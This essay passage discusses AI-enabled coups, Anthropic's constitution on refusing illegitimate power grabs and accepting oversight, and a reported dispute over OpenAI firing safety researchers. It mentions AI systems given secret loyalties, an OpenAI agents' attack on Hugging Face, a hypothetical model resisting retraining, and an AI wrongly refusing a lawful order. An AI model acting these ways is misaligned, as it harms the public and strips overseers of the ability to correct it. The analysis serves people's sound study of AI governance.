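We can use the same model to weigh Frey's objection. Suppose that sharing the decision weakened people's sense of responsibility and tripled each approver's risk of being corrupt to 6%, with a tenth of that risk still coming from the common cause. The chance that all three are corrupt would be about 0.6%, still less than a third of the risk from one trusted person. But the chance that a corrupt approver could block a sound order would rise to about 16%. Crowding out therefore seems more likely to paralyse an organisation than to help a group take it over.

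### AI systems that refuse to help seize power

The largest informal check on rulers is that they need other people's help. A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to obey, officials to process the orders and technicians to keep communications running. Any of them can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check by doing these people's work.

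AI could make a coup easier in three ways. Developers might build systems that are loyal to a head of state or chief executive instead of to the law. Somebody might give a system a loyalty that its other users do not know about. Or a few people might have sole access to systems far more capable than anyone else's. The danger could come from the leaders of an AI company as well as from a government.

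Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check them for secret loyalties, and prevent any small group from having exclusive use of the most powerful systems. Wider access makes a coup harder but lets more people misuse the systems in other ways. The argument depends on AI becoming good enough to replace many soldiers and officials, and on rivals not having similar systems to resist with.

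Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The constitution compares Claude to the many people whose cooperation a seizure of power has traditionally required. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Claude should never help with the most extreme attempts to seize control of society.

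Fair elections and ordinary business also give some people power over others, so these judgements will sometimes be hard. A government that declares an emergency may be defending democracy or ending it, and an AI system that sees only a small part of the situation could wrongly refuse a lawful order.

A plot that relies on many people is also more likely to meet a refusal than one that relies on copies of a single model. Suppose that a plot needs 100 people and that each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is about 0.003%. If one model does all the work instead, and there is a 10% chance that its training failed to make it refuse, the chance of no refusal is 10%. Soldiers influence each other, so their choices are far from independent, but they still vary more than the choices of copies of one model. Using several models from different developers would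 restore some of that variety.

AI could also help check people in less dramatic ways, for example by examining every approval an official gives instead of the small sample human auditors have time for. Such a monitor would be useful even if its motives were imperfect, as long as it failed in different ways from the officials it watched.

### Who sets the rules for the AI?

Anthropic also tells Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development, because today's models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it. Claude can object to an instruction and decline to help, but it should not lie, sabotage the work, or resist retraining or shutdown. If this kind of safety conflicts with its broader ethics, Claude should generally put safety first.

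Claude is not supposed to resist retraining, so its refusals protect against misuse only while the people who control its training want them to. A model that resisted retraining would avoid this weakness but have a worse one, because if its values were bad, it could resist having them corrected. This makes AI systems poor candidates for the final say while nobody can verify their motives.

The power to change an AI system's refusals needs the same safeguards as any other dangerous power. Changes could require approval from several people with different loyalties, and outsiders could test whether the system still refuses. Publishing the rules lets employees and customers notice when a model breaks them. But Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, so outsiders can learn little from it about how a specialised model would behave.

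A legislature could require every developer's models to refuse some requests. That would protect the public from a company's leaders, but a government planning to stay in power illegally could try to rewrite the law. Madison would divide the job so that the people who write the rule do not also train the model or judge whether it complies.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge whether a company is treating its internal critics fairly. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an independent AI evaluation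 organisation that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected the three of leaking model designs.

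Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny sharing confidential information outside OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, they say they acted within its norms and their own jobs, and that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni was working on commitments between companies to keep AI systems easy to monitor, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

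Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

Parts of both accounts could be true. Employees can break a real rule while doing valuable safety work, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. Disappearing messages might hide a leak or be an ordinary precaution. The two sides may also disagree about whether information is still sensitive once someone has removed the details.

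OpenAI holds most of the evidence that could settle the matter, and it also wrote the rules, ran the investigation and chose the punishment. If its account is correct, it cannot easily prove it without revealing the information it wants to protect. If the researchers are right, the company has removed people who were helping outsiders check its work. According to Rep. Casar's office, OpenAI had itself referred lawmakers to assessments of the Hugging Face incident by METR and Redwood Research.

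Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on October 29 to ask what the three people it had fired had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. Constantin reports that they also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. The representatives said that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, and that executives had replied that the tests needed to move fast. If that is right, the people who noticed the problem lacked the authority to fix it.

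A letter from members of Congress cannot force a company to hand over evidence. An independent investigator with the power to do so could read the messages, interview both sides in private and publish a finding without revealing any model designs. Neither OpenAI nor its critics should choose the investigator.

The researchers also want OpenAI to keep its promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has not abandoned its safety commitment. Even with that access, evaluators need employees who will explain which records matter and where earlier tests went wrong. Employees who think they could be fired for such a conversation may answer only the questions they have to, whether or not OpenAI had good reasons for these three dismissals.
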